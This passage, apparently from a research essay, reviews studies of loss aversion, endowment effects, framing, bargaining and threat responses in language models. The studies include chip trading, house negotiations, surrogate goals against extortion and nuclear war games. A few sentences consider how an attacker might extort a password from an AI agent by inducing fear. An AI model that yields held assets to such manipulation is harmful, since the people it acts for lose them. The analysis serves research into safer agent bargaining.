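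These explanations lead to different predictions about demands. An agent that relies on inference might give up a password if someone persuaded it that the current arrangement was a mistake, but a threat alone would not give it that reason. An agent that imitates people might respond according to its role, such as a loyal guard or a frightened clerk. Only attachment would make an agent demand more for something simply because it already had it.

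### Why choices and prices can disagree

In people, status quo bias and the endowment effect often appear together. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who owned wine worth $200 a bottle at auction and would neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price. A model whose buying price is higher than its selling price would do both at a price between the two. Qwen3-4B's average prices imply that at $6.50 it would sell a mug it had and buy one it lacked, leaving the status quo in either case.

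No published experiment seems to have given one model both the pricing test and the budget test under matching conditions. GPT-4o comes closest. Its selling price was only about 6% above its buying price in the benchmark, and it modestly preferred the labelled budget in Horton's experiment. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The budget question lists "maintain present budget amounts" as an answer, while a request for a price offers no such option and assumes that a trade might happen. A model can also use shop and resale prices to value a mug, but a highway budget has no market price. In the budget question, the model therefore has less information besides the label to base its answer on. Similarly, the label had more influence on people whose preferences were weak.

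Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions would test the endowment effect and status quo bias together. Students playing the head of a consulting firm in an old building stated how much more rent they would pay to move to a better one. Others started in the better building and stated how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. In both versions, the new landlord covered the moving costs. When both answers were converted to a common base, the first group valued the difference between the buildings at 10.1% of the rent and the second at 22.4%. Asking a language model the same two questions would test whether the current arrangement affects the prices it states as well as the options it chooses.

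## Losses against gains in gambles and crisis scenarios

Prices and budget choices can reflect factors other than loss aversion, such as shop prices or a guess about why an arrangement exists. A coin-toss bet excludes most of these because it offers just one sum to win and another to lose. Researchers have used such bets to estimate the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, in many language models. On plain bets, most recent estimates are much closer to 1 than to the usual human figure of about 2. Some are far from both, and adding a short text to the prompt can change the estimates.

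### How a bet gives a value for λ

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a toss of a fair coin that wins it G or loses it L. If it takes small sums at face value but multiplies losses by λ, then:

value of accepting = ½G − ½λL

value of refusing = 0

The agent is indifferent when G = λL, so λ is G / L at that point. An agent indifferent to a bet that wins $6 or loses $4 has a λ of 1.5.

Experimenters rarely find the exact indifference point, so they bracket it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, kept the gain at $6 and raised the loss in $1 steps. If a model accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused one of $5, its λ lay between 6/5 and 6/4, and they recorded the midpoint, 1.35.

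Refusing a bet also leaves things as they are, which complicates the reading. An agent with a λ of 1 and a fixed preference for the status quo worth 75 cents would also accept the $4 loss and refuse the $5 one. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary the gain as well as the loss. A fixed preference matters less as the stakes grow, while loss aversion demands the same ratio of gain to loss at every stake. Tak and colleagues did this with gains and losses from $5 to $14, and fitted the answers to a formula:

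probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁G + b₂L))

Here λ is −b₂ / b₁, and b₀ captures any general reluctance or eagerness to bet.

### Estimates close to 1

Tak and colleagues found a λ of about 1 for the Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering. These models also asked less to sell a mug than they would pay for one, so they lacked the human bias in both tests. The fits made little sense for several models that did not reason first, because these models were more likely to accept a gamble when the possible loss was larger. Tak and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand the task.

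Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between an even gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. In the two models they studied most closely, the estimates ranged from 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and from 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano, depending on how they presented the choices. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and at most 10% of the time when it was lower.

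The results were different when Marks and Vollberg asked the same models to rate how each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of that size only about halfway to the bottom. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when a model rated all the outcomes in one prompt, and the ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did. A model's description of how bad a loss would be is therefore poor evidence of what it would risk to avoid it.

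Two other studies also found weaker loss aversion in models than in people by default. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a λ of 1.54 for a Qwen model. Yee and Koh's *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (2026) reports the same pattern across four models.

The human value of λ is disputed. Besides Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three analyses of earlier experiments. A review of 150 studies estimated λ at 1.96, and a review of 17 studies put it at 1.31. Yechiam and a colleague reanalysed the larger review's data and found a λ of 1.07 for bets where gains and losses were the same size and came in no particular order. If that last figure is right, a model with a λ of 1.07 weighs losses against gains much as people do.

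In the earlier example of a thing worth 10 to the agent, a λ of 0.88 puts the threshold for deterrence at 11.4, and a λ of 1.59 puts it at 6.3. A threshold near the lower figure would still make an agent noticeably easier to deter, but most of the individual models behave much more like an agent with no loss aversion.

### Estimates at the edge of the scale

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports less orderly results. Wang and colleagues used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for a study in Vietnam, where the human λ was 2.63. Each pair has a safer and a riskier option, and the models answered each pair 256 times. They then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", choosing phrases that each model treated as roughly equivalent.

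| Estimated λ | Numbers only | Phrases in the safer option, questions without losses | Phrases in the safer option, all questions | Phrases in the riskier option | Phrases in both options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
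| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

With numbers only, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a fitted value of 1.50 and GPT-5 mini had one of 4.00. The values 0.01 and 4.00 appear to be the limits of the fitting procedure, so they show only that the best fit lay at or beyond those limits. By the paper's criteria, prospect theory described the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B too poorly for their parameters to be very informative.

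For the second column of estimates, Wang and colleagues changed only questions in which nobody could lose anything, yet the estimate of λ for Mistral fell from 0.57 to 0.01 and the one for Qwen2.5 7B jumped from one limit to the other. The procedure estimates λ together with two other parameters, and the prompts included some of the model's previous answers, so changing questions that don't involve losses can still affect the estimate of λ.

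The lotteries also give imprecise estimates of λ near 1. Only seven of the 35 pairs involve losses. An agent that takes the sums at face value should pick the riskier option in the first of these pairs only when λ is below 0.29, and in the second only when λ is below 1.53. The other five have still higher cut-offs. An agent with a λ of 0.5 and one with a λ of 1.5 would give the same seven answers if they always chose what they preferred, so the fit can separate them only because a model's choices are partly random.

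The instructions may explain some of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer directly, and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. That suits a study of quick, intuitive choice, but an agent at work would usually be free to calculate, as the Qwen3 models were when their λ was measured at 1.

### Choices in which every outcome is a loss

The target of a compellent threat must surrender something or risk punishment. Both options are losses, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out of the comparison, and the choice depends on whether the agent prefers a gamble to a certain loss. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) met the same problem in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* when they fitted choices between pure losses. Raising λ has the same effect on such choices as making the agent choose its preferred option more consistently, and for several models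 the standard fit produced a λ of 1,000.

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) gave four GPT models a choice between a certain loss of 35, 45 or 55 and a gamble with even odds of losing nothing or losing 1.68 to 5 times that amount. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. An agent that maximised expected value would gamble on 25% of these trials, so more gambling does not by itself amount to risk-seeking. But if the trend carried over to threats, the newer models in this group would be more willing to defy them.

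Ge and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 20 in all, and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 came close to maximising expected payoff and stayed consistent when gains were changed into losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were much less consistent than the reasoning models, and also less consistent than people. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

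However, their measure of consistency cannot distinguish a payoff maximiser from someone who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as people do in prospect theory. Both flip their choices when gains become losses of the same size, and the measure gives a full score to any model that does so. The correlations between reasoning models' choices and those of a payoff maximiser, which range from 0.86 to 1, are better evidence that these models lack the human pattern.

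### The same outcome described as a gain or a loss

A strict test of framing keeps the final outcomes the same and changes only the description. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. In the first, you receive 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In the second, you receive 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both problems, the choice is between ending with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

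Bini and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 this pair of questions and other classic ones. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three times and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times. Telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced the biases modestly. The more capable models of that period answered more like humans, whereas the reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested had moved away from the human pattern.

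Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested framing in situations closer to a dispute over holdings. The five models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each had to act as a chief executive, a worker, a coach or a national leader. Every scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording, and every choice had three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two points. The models made 2,550 decisions, 800 of them in purely mathematical versions.

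The table gives the percentage of answers for the safe, middle and risky options, in that order. Some rows add up to less than 100 because a few answers were unusable. The last column shows how much the average score rose from the gain wording to the loss wording, averaged over the five models, where safe counts as 0, middle as 1 and risky as 2.

| Scenario | Gain wording (%) | Loss wording (%) | Rise in risk score |
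|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 / 10.4 / 0.8 | 8.0 / 6.4 / 85.6 | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 / 32.5 / 0 | 25.2 / 74.8 / 0 | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6 / 45.4 / 0 | 24.2 / 75.0 / 0.8 | +0.32 |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0 / 56.7 / 3.3 | 24.8 / 68.8 / 6.4 | +0.19 |
| Business merger | 62.4 / 37.6 / 0 | 65.6 / 34.4 / 0 | −0.03 |
| Trade route | 82.1 / 17.9 / 0 | 88.0 / 12.0 / 0 | −0.04 |
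| Career change | 41.6 / 52.0 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 12.0 / 0 | −0.51 |

In the border dispute, the safe option was to negotiate for half the territory and the middle option was to send matching forces. Negotiation made up 67.5% of answers under the gain wording and 25.2% under the loss wording. The wording had almost no effect in the trade dispute, and in the career scenario it had the opposite effect to the one prospect theory predicts.

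The largest framing effect in Payne's tables, by a wide margin, is in the championship game, a civilian scenario, and even the reversed effect in the career scenario is larger than any of the military ones. This contradicts the abstract, which states that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The discussion is closer to the data when it groups sport with the military scenarios. The effects in the openly military scenarios did mostly go in the direction that prospect theory predicts, while those in the civilian scenarios went three different ways.

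These results do not measure the loss-aversion coefficient, λ. Suppose a leader already regards the whole disputed area, worth one point, as theirs. Negotiating then means a sure loss of half a point, and sending forces means an even chance of losing the whole point. With the human curvature of 0.88, the sure loss weighs 0.54λ and the gamble 0.50λ, so the leader gambles whatever λ is. A model with no loss aversion could therefore show the whole border effect if it treated the territory as its own and disliked a sure loss more than a gamble with the same expected loss.

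### When the wording changes the situation

Payne's gain and loss wordings describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is level with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. Even an unbiased coach who cares only about the title should play the two differently. With the score level, a certain lead of half a point wins the game, while the gambles leave a good chance of no lead at all. At 15 points down, protecting the current margin guarantees defeat, so an all-out attack risks nothing that matters. GPT-4o gave this reason, writing that a cautious approach was unlikely to change the result. Prospect theory is therefore least needed to explain this scenario, which produced the largest framing effect in the study.

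The career scenario has a similar problem, with the opposite result. Its loss version describes an industry in decline with widespread layoffs, and its safe option is a guaranteed job in a stable field. Someone who may soon be out of work has good reason to take that job. The gain version mentions no such danger, so taking a little more risk is easier to justify.

The border dispute is harder to dismiss because both versions begin the same way, with another state's forces taking up positions in a frontier region that the model's state claims. But the loss version adds that the region rightfully belongs to the model's state, while the gain version presents the incursion as a justification for expanding control. Since sending troops is self-defence in the first and opportunism in the second, a leader who cared about law or the opinion of allies could reasonably choose differently in the two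 versions, even without a reference point.

An explanation from o3 that Payne prints suggests the same. In it, o3 calculates that all three options have the same expected value, then chooses to send matching forces on the grounds that negotiating would reward the incursion and invite more. It also calls the deployment legally defensible. As in Schelling's account, a fear of further demands does not require loss aversion. The explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, but it shows that the scenario provides reasons other than loss aversion for sending forces.

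The pattern across models also suggests that the framing effect is more than a simple arithmetic error. Payne found only a limited link between calculating expected values and resisting the effect, and the models that reasoned at length were no less affected as a group. This seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' findings for reasoning models, but the results are compatible if reasoning removes the effect of labels on plain sums of money without stopping a model from responding to facts about law, danger or remaining time.

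A better version of the border test would hold constant the history, the legal claim and the likely reaction of allies, and describe the same settlement either as keeping half the territory or as losing half. It would also have to add a demand on the model. In Payne's scenario, the rival has already moved in and the model decides how to respond, so the model is closer to the party that compels than to the party being compelled. Models did receive threats in the nuclear crises that Payne simulated in 2026.

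### The mathematical versions

Payne also tested GPT-4o and o3 on versions with no story, and found further evidence that the effect lies in language. The models saw only symbols, with a starting state below the reference point in the loss version and at the reference point in the gain version. When allowed to declare a tie, o3 did so in all 200 cases and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose, both models took the certain option every time, in both the loss and gain versions.

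But the prompt also defined the value of a change as equal to the change itself, which is a linear value function with a λ of 1. The task was to choose the action with the highest expected value, so any other answer would have been a mistake. o3's response noted that the stated function made the decision-maker risk-neutral. The result shows that both models can follow a specified value function, but not what they would do with the same numbers if the prompt specified none.

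The forced choices are more informative because the instructions did not say how to break a tie. Both models preferred certainty whichever way the problem was framed. Marks and Vollberg found a similar preference. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, most of their models took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials. Those trials mixed gains with losses, so they do not show how the models treat sure losses alone. Still, a preference for certainty would make an agent more likely to surrender to a compellent threat, since the result of surrender is known.

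### A fixed weight or a response to the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether text can change λ. With no added text, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. Adding the abstract of the review that found strong loss aversion in people raised its λ on the same bets to 1.79. With the abstract of the reanalysis that found almost none, its λ was 1.04. Qwen2.5's λ also rose, but only from 1.05 to 1.17.

They had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this may come from following that instruction. Another of their experiments omitted it. The prompt described an invented study in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, then asked the model for its own choices. Qwen2.5's λ was 1.74 after reading about people who avoided losses and about 0.93 after reading about people who sought gains. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, roughly 1.24 against 1.07. Changing the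 size of the invented study from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were copying the described behaviour rather than weighing it as evidence.

Assigned roles have a similar effect. Yee and Koh raised the loss aversion of their four models to the human level or above by giving them profiles to play. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act as someone who was afraid, it refused every bet, so they could not estimate λ. When they instead induced fear through the model's internal activations, it required an extra gain before it would accept any possible loss.

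On this evidence, current models do not give losses a fixed, human-sized weight. Given only a plain bet, reasoning models weigh losses and gains about equally (λ close to 1), fairly consistently across studies. Added text can move a model well away from this default, in a direction that depends on the text. Even translating the border dispute into French more than halved the framing effect, which is hard to reconcile with a stable attitude to loss.

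Unlike a plain bet, a real demand involves the agent's role, its history and a message from the other party, any of which could change how it treats losses. If λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79, the threat needed to deter the agent from taking something worth 10 would fall from 9.2 to 5.6, but the threat needed to make it hand that thing over would stay at 10. Someone trying to extort a password would therefore gain nothing by making the agent more loss-averse. Making it act frightened might work better, if it then avoided the risk of refusing as Qwen3 avoided every bet.

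## Bargaining over holdings and giving in to threats

Unlike a bet, a negotiation involves another party who wants what the agent holds and either offers something for it or threatens harm to get it. In bargaining experiments so far, language models have mostly given up their holdings readily, often on poor terms. Their responses to threats are harder to interpret, because some models seemed to refuse every threat while others gave in to threats that could not hurt them.

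### A game of trading chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Every player started with ten chips of each colour, in games with two, three or four colours. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a random private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Players could see everyone's chips and all past trades, but not the other players' values.

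On each turn, one player offered some chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another. The other two decided separately whether to accept, and if both did, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine proposals, and each player earned the increase in the value of their chips. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it to the second player creates a gain of $0.70, which the two can share by trading it for green chips.

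The researchers paid 216 people to play 144 games, then replayed the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were purpose-built programs that estimated the other players' values, updated those estimates after every response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. Each group contained only one kind of player. To score the groups, the researchers calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off.

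| Players | Share of possible gain, two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's average gain from accepted offers, three colours | Chips offered per chip requested in those offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

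GPT-4o and people achieved similar totals in different ways. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often refused, but the Bayesian agents still ended with the highest totals.

### What an endowment effect would do to the trades

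The clearest sign of an endowment effect in this game would be a player refusing a trade that would raise their payoff. Qian and colleagues describe a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 each and refused to give up three of them for two green chips, though the trade would have gained the player $0.10. Anyone who valued their own chips at more than 1.11 times the stated amount would have refused.

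The researchers count refusals that cost a player money in hindsight, but do not report what share of profitable offers each kind of player refused. A refusal can also have other causes. The player may be waiting for a better offer, trying to look tough or making an arithmetic mistake.

The total gains provide a better test, because an endowment effect would prevent many trades. Suppose every player multiplies the value of the chips they would give up by m. In the example with blue chips, let r be the number of green chips paid for each blue one:

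the first player sells if 0.50r > m × 0.20

the second player buys if 0.90 > m × 0.50r

Both conditions can hold only if m² is below 4.5, which means m must be below about 2.12. The m is squared because each player gives up chips it already owns. With an m of 2.25, the usual figure for human loss aversion, the players could not agree on any price, even though one values blue chips more than four times as much as the other does.

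With random values, if m were 2.25, both players would want a trade in only about 14% of two-colour games, so the average share of the possible gain could be no higher than that. People achieved 60%, GPT-4o 69% and Gemini 42%, so none of these groups can have had a general endowment effect that large for chips. A much smaller effect would still be compatible with the results.

Gemini's low totals don't look like reluctance to part with chips either. In the two-colour game, it lost an average of $0.31 on each accepted proposal it made, although the prompt told it never to propose a trade that lost money. A player who overvalued their own chips would make the opposite mistake and demand too much in return. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which the researchers also tested, were more conservative. About 90% of their offers were one-for-one swaps, so their holdings could hardly change in nine turns.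 That might be status quo bias, but Qian and colleagues connect it with a known tendency of small models to repeat a simple pattern.

The game was also unlikely to produce an endowment effect. The chips have fixed cash values, like the tokens in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's experiment, which produced no endowment effect. When a model received an offer, its prompt stated how much accepting would change its total wealth. The model therefore only had to check whether this net sum was positive, rather than weigh a loss of some chips against a gain of others. The human players saw a similar calculation on their screens.

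All players also started with the same holdings, so the experiment has no equivalent of Knetsch's two groups, one with mugs and one with chocolate. The researchers could create one by giving a player 15 red chips and 5 blue ones in one game and the reverse in another, with the same private values in both. A player with an endowment effect would end up with more red chips in the first game than in the second, even after every chance to trade.

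### How firmly sellers hold on to a house

In the chip game, every player both buys and sells. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, separated the roles in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The prompt gave the seller a private valuation of $225,000 and the buyer a valuation of $235,000, so any price between the two would leave both better off than no deal. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared them with people who had negotiated over the same house.

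To measure how each side conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its successive offers. The curve has a steep middle part, where the offers change fastest, and a number a sets how steep it is. The steep part lasts about 1.32 / |a| turns. If the whole negotiation lasts T turns, their Concession-Rigidity Index is:

index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

An index near 1 means the negotiator held firm most of the time and conceded in a short burst, while an index near 0 means it conceded steadily throughout.

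| Negotiators | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

Sellers were more rigid than buyers in every row, and the gap was much larger for the models than for people. The prices suggest that this gap doesn't reflect owners' reluctance to give up the house. People split the difference, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically sold at the seller's minimum, which gave the buyer the entire gain. The index measures when a negotiator concedes, not how much, so a seller who holds out for several turns and then drops to the minimum scores as rigid.

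The buyers' low scores are just as hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues take GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.008 as a sign that it was too compliant as a buyer. But the model's offers centred on $225,000 and it usually paid that price, so it had hardly anything to concede.

The gap between the two private values also limits how large an endowment effect could have been. A seller who added more than 4.4% to the stated value would have wanted over $235,000, which was the buyer's value, so no sale could have satisfied both sides. The models did reach deals, typically well below that price. But as in the chip game, the prompt supplied the value. A seller that accepts $225,000 after reading that the house is worth $225,000 to them may be following an instruction rather than using any valuation of its own.

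Shah and colleagues also varied the disagreement point by giving one or both sides a better or worse alternative to a deal, along with more or less time pressure. This should change the price, because a seller with another good offer can hold out for more. But GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in both cases when the prompt described the house. Each model seems to have tended towards one price regardless of what either side stood to lose if talks failed. Such an agent could look stubborn in one role and submissive in the other without valuing its holdings differently.

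A larger tournament with stronger models also found little sign of owners holding on too long. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over ordinary products among five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most successful sellers opened far above their minimum price and came down gradually, which earned them the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers who conceded quickly got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals. The prompts included similar bargaining advice, so a model's firmness may partly reflect how well it followed that advice.

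In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was no deal. Sellers still accepted less than their minimum in up to 2.3% of these cases (GPT-4.1), though o3 never did. Buyers exceeded their maximum in at most 0.4%. An endowment effect would make sellers less likely to sell below their minimum. But the seller also names the first price, so ownership is not the only difference between the two roles.

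Bergemann and colleagues also showed that training can change how hard an agent holds out. They first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate successful negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but reduced that share somewhat. They attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. Training rewards can therefore make an agent more or less willing to give something up without changing how much the agent values it.

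### Ordinary, surrogate and pointless threats

Refusing a threat may leave an agent worse off, whereas an agent that refuses a price in the experiments so far keeps what it has. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone backs a demand on the model's user with a threat, and the model decides for the user whether to give in.

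In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its business directory. Each scenario has three versions of the threat:

- In the ordinary version, refusal leads to real harm. The company will spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- In the surrogate version, the company will burn the same amount of its own money instead, which does the owner no harm.
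- In the pointless version, the threatener will spend the money on something irrelevant. The paper's example of this type is baking pineapple pizzas.

The surrogate version comes from a proposal for making conflicts between AI agents less destructive. The user gives the agent a surrogate goal: to care as much about preventing the money from being burned as about preventing the harm. The threatener then has the same chance of success with either threat. If it threatens to burn the money and the agent refuses, the user is unharmed. For this to work, the agent must give in to surrogate threats exactly as often as it would have to ordinary ones, while still ignoring pointless threats.

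Instructing models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. In one, the model used three separate conversations to check for a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answer the rewritten version without access to the original. The other trained GPT-3.5 on surrogate threats paired with its own earlier answers to the ordinary ones, and the training carried over to scenarios outside the training data.

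This success shows that how often an agent gives in to threats can be a poor measure of how much it values its holdings. The trained model was protecting the same holdings for the same users, and it gave in to threats to burn money about as often as it had given in to threats of real harm, even though burning the money would have cost those users nothing. Someone who saw only its responses to these surrogate threats might conclude that it placed little value on what it was giving up, when it had actually learned to respond to a different consequence.

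### Refusing everything and surrendering to nothing

The results most relevant to whether agents overvalue what they hold come from preliminary tests, run before the researchers settled on their final prompts. Some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones.

Neither pattern looks like the result of weighing the holding against the harm. Under the rule given earlier, a target gives in once the expected punishment exceeds the value it places on the holding. An endowment effect raises that threshold but does not remove it. A target that refuses however severe the harm behaves as if the holding were infinitely valuable, which no ordinary endowment effect would explain. A fixed rule against giving in to extortion would explain it better, and such a rule can be sensible for an agent with a reputation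 to protect. The target would also refuse every time if the range of harms were too narrow to reach the threshold.

Giving in to pointless threats breaks the rule in the opposite direction. A threat to bake pizzas, if carried out, would do the target no harm, so the target should refuse whenever the thing demanded has any value. An endowment effect would strengthen the case for refusing. A model that gives in equally often to harmful and pointless threats seems to be responding to the form of a threat rather than its content.

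Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation. People rarely make threats they know to be pointless, so even odd threats usually work in the text that models learn from. If someone demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the target probably has some reason to mind. The model may then be comparing the holding with a harm it has inferred. But to give in equally often to each threat, it would have to infer about as much harm from the pizzas as from damaging rumours or being forced to move out of one's home.

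Because neither pattern was useful for testing surrogate goals, the researchers wrote prompts to change both. The final prompts told the model to maximise the user's expected utility, avoid common human biases, never give in to silly or ineffective threats, and always give in to highly effective ones. In the prompts' examples, a parent should pay a kidnapper $50,000, but a restaurant owner should not pay $10,000 to stop a customer from destroying a meal.

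The researchers then presented each ordinary threat to each model 20 times. They chart how often the models gave in to the threat in each scenario but give no overall rate. Even an exact rate would be weak evidence of the models' own tendencies, because the prompt specified when to give in and warned against biases like the endowment effect. The models were of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so newer ones may respond differently even to the same prompts.

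The scenarios also omit some of the information required for a threshold calculation. The restaurant scenario gives the price of the listing and the cost to the company of spreading rumours, but describes the harm to the restaurant only in general terms. A model could reasonably pay or refuse depending on its estimate of that harm.

The scenarios already contain placeholders for sums of money, so a researcher could adapt them to find the amount at which the model refuses, by stating the harm and its probability and then raising the demand. A second version could test for the endowment effect. In the original, the owner must hand over $5,000 already in the bank, whereas in the new version the owner must turn down $5,000 they are about to receive from a catering contract. If the threatened harm were the same and the model refused the first demand more readily, prior ownership would be a plausible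 reason. The prompt would have to leave out the advice on when to give in.

### Threats and offers with the same outcome

Refusing a threat can also leave both parties without something they wanted. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that when language-model agents negotiated a meeting time, up to 44.7% of the negotiations in which one agent tried to coerce the other ended without a deal.

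Comparing threats with offers would come closer to the original question, because a threat involves a possible loss and an offer a possible gain. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, a study by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond forthcoming in 2026, examines how language-model agents reason about the two, according to Smith and colleagues.

A threat and an offer can lead to the same final holdings. Suppose another party wants a password that is worth x to the agent holding it. In the offer, the agent has no credit and will receive credit worth g if it hands over the password. In the threat, the agent already has that credit and will lose it unless it hands over the password. In both cases, the agent ends up with either the password or the credit.

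An agent without a reference point hands over the password when g exceeds x, in both cases. For an agent with loss aversion, the conditions differ:

offer: it hands over the password if g > λx

threat: it hands over the password if λg > λx, which means g > x

If an agent's holding is worth x = 10 and its loss-aversion coefficient is λ = 2.25, an offer has to exceed 22.5 to get the agent to give the holding up, while a threat works once it puts more than 10 in credit at risk. Someone who wants the holding would therefore spend much less by threatening the agent than by paying it.

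The prediction is different if the endowment effect comes from ownership itself. If owning the password multiplies its value by 2.25, but credit that the agent holds only to spend keeps its face value, both the offer and the threat need to exceed 22.5. Comparing the offer with the threat could therefore distinguish two explanations that predict the same ratio between compellence and deterrence.

A comparison of threats and offers would need careful wording, because a threat also shows that the other party is willing to do harm. A model might refuse a threat to avoid further demands, or because it was trained not to cooperate with extortion. To make further demands less of a concern, the prompt could state that the other party will make no contact after this exchange. The effect of training is harder to remove, but an automatic rule, rather than a hostile person, could impose the loss. If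 the difference between threats and offers then disappeared, loss aversion would be unlikely to have caused it.

Some proposals are hard to classify as threats or offers. One example of an effective threat in Oesterheld and colleagues' prompt is an employee who asks for a reasonable raise and will otherwise join a competitor. The demand is a threat if the employer regards the employee's future work as something it already has, because the departure is then a loss, but it is an offer to sell at a higher price if the employer sees that work as something it must buy each year. An experimenter would therefore have to specify what the agent has, and what it can expect to keep, before the other party makes its demand.

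## Threats between language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the experiments with scripted threats, a model made one decision and could not threaten back. War games between models remove both limits. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. No model made a concession. The rules of the game gave every player a good reason not to yield, so this result may not show extreme attachment to what each side held.

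### How the game works

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current choice.

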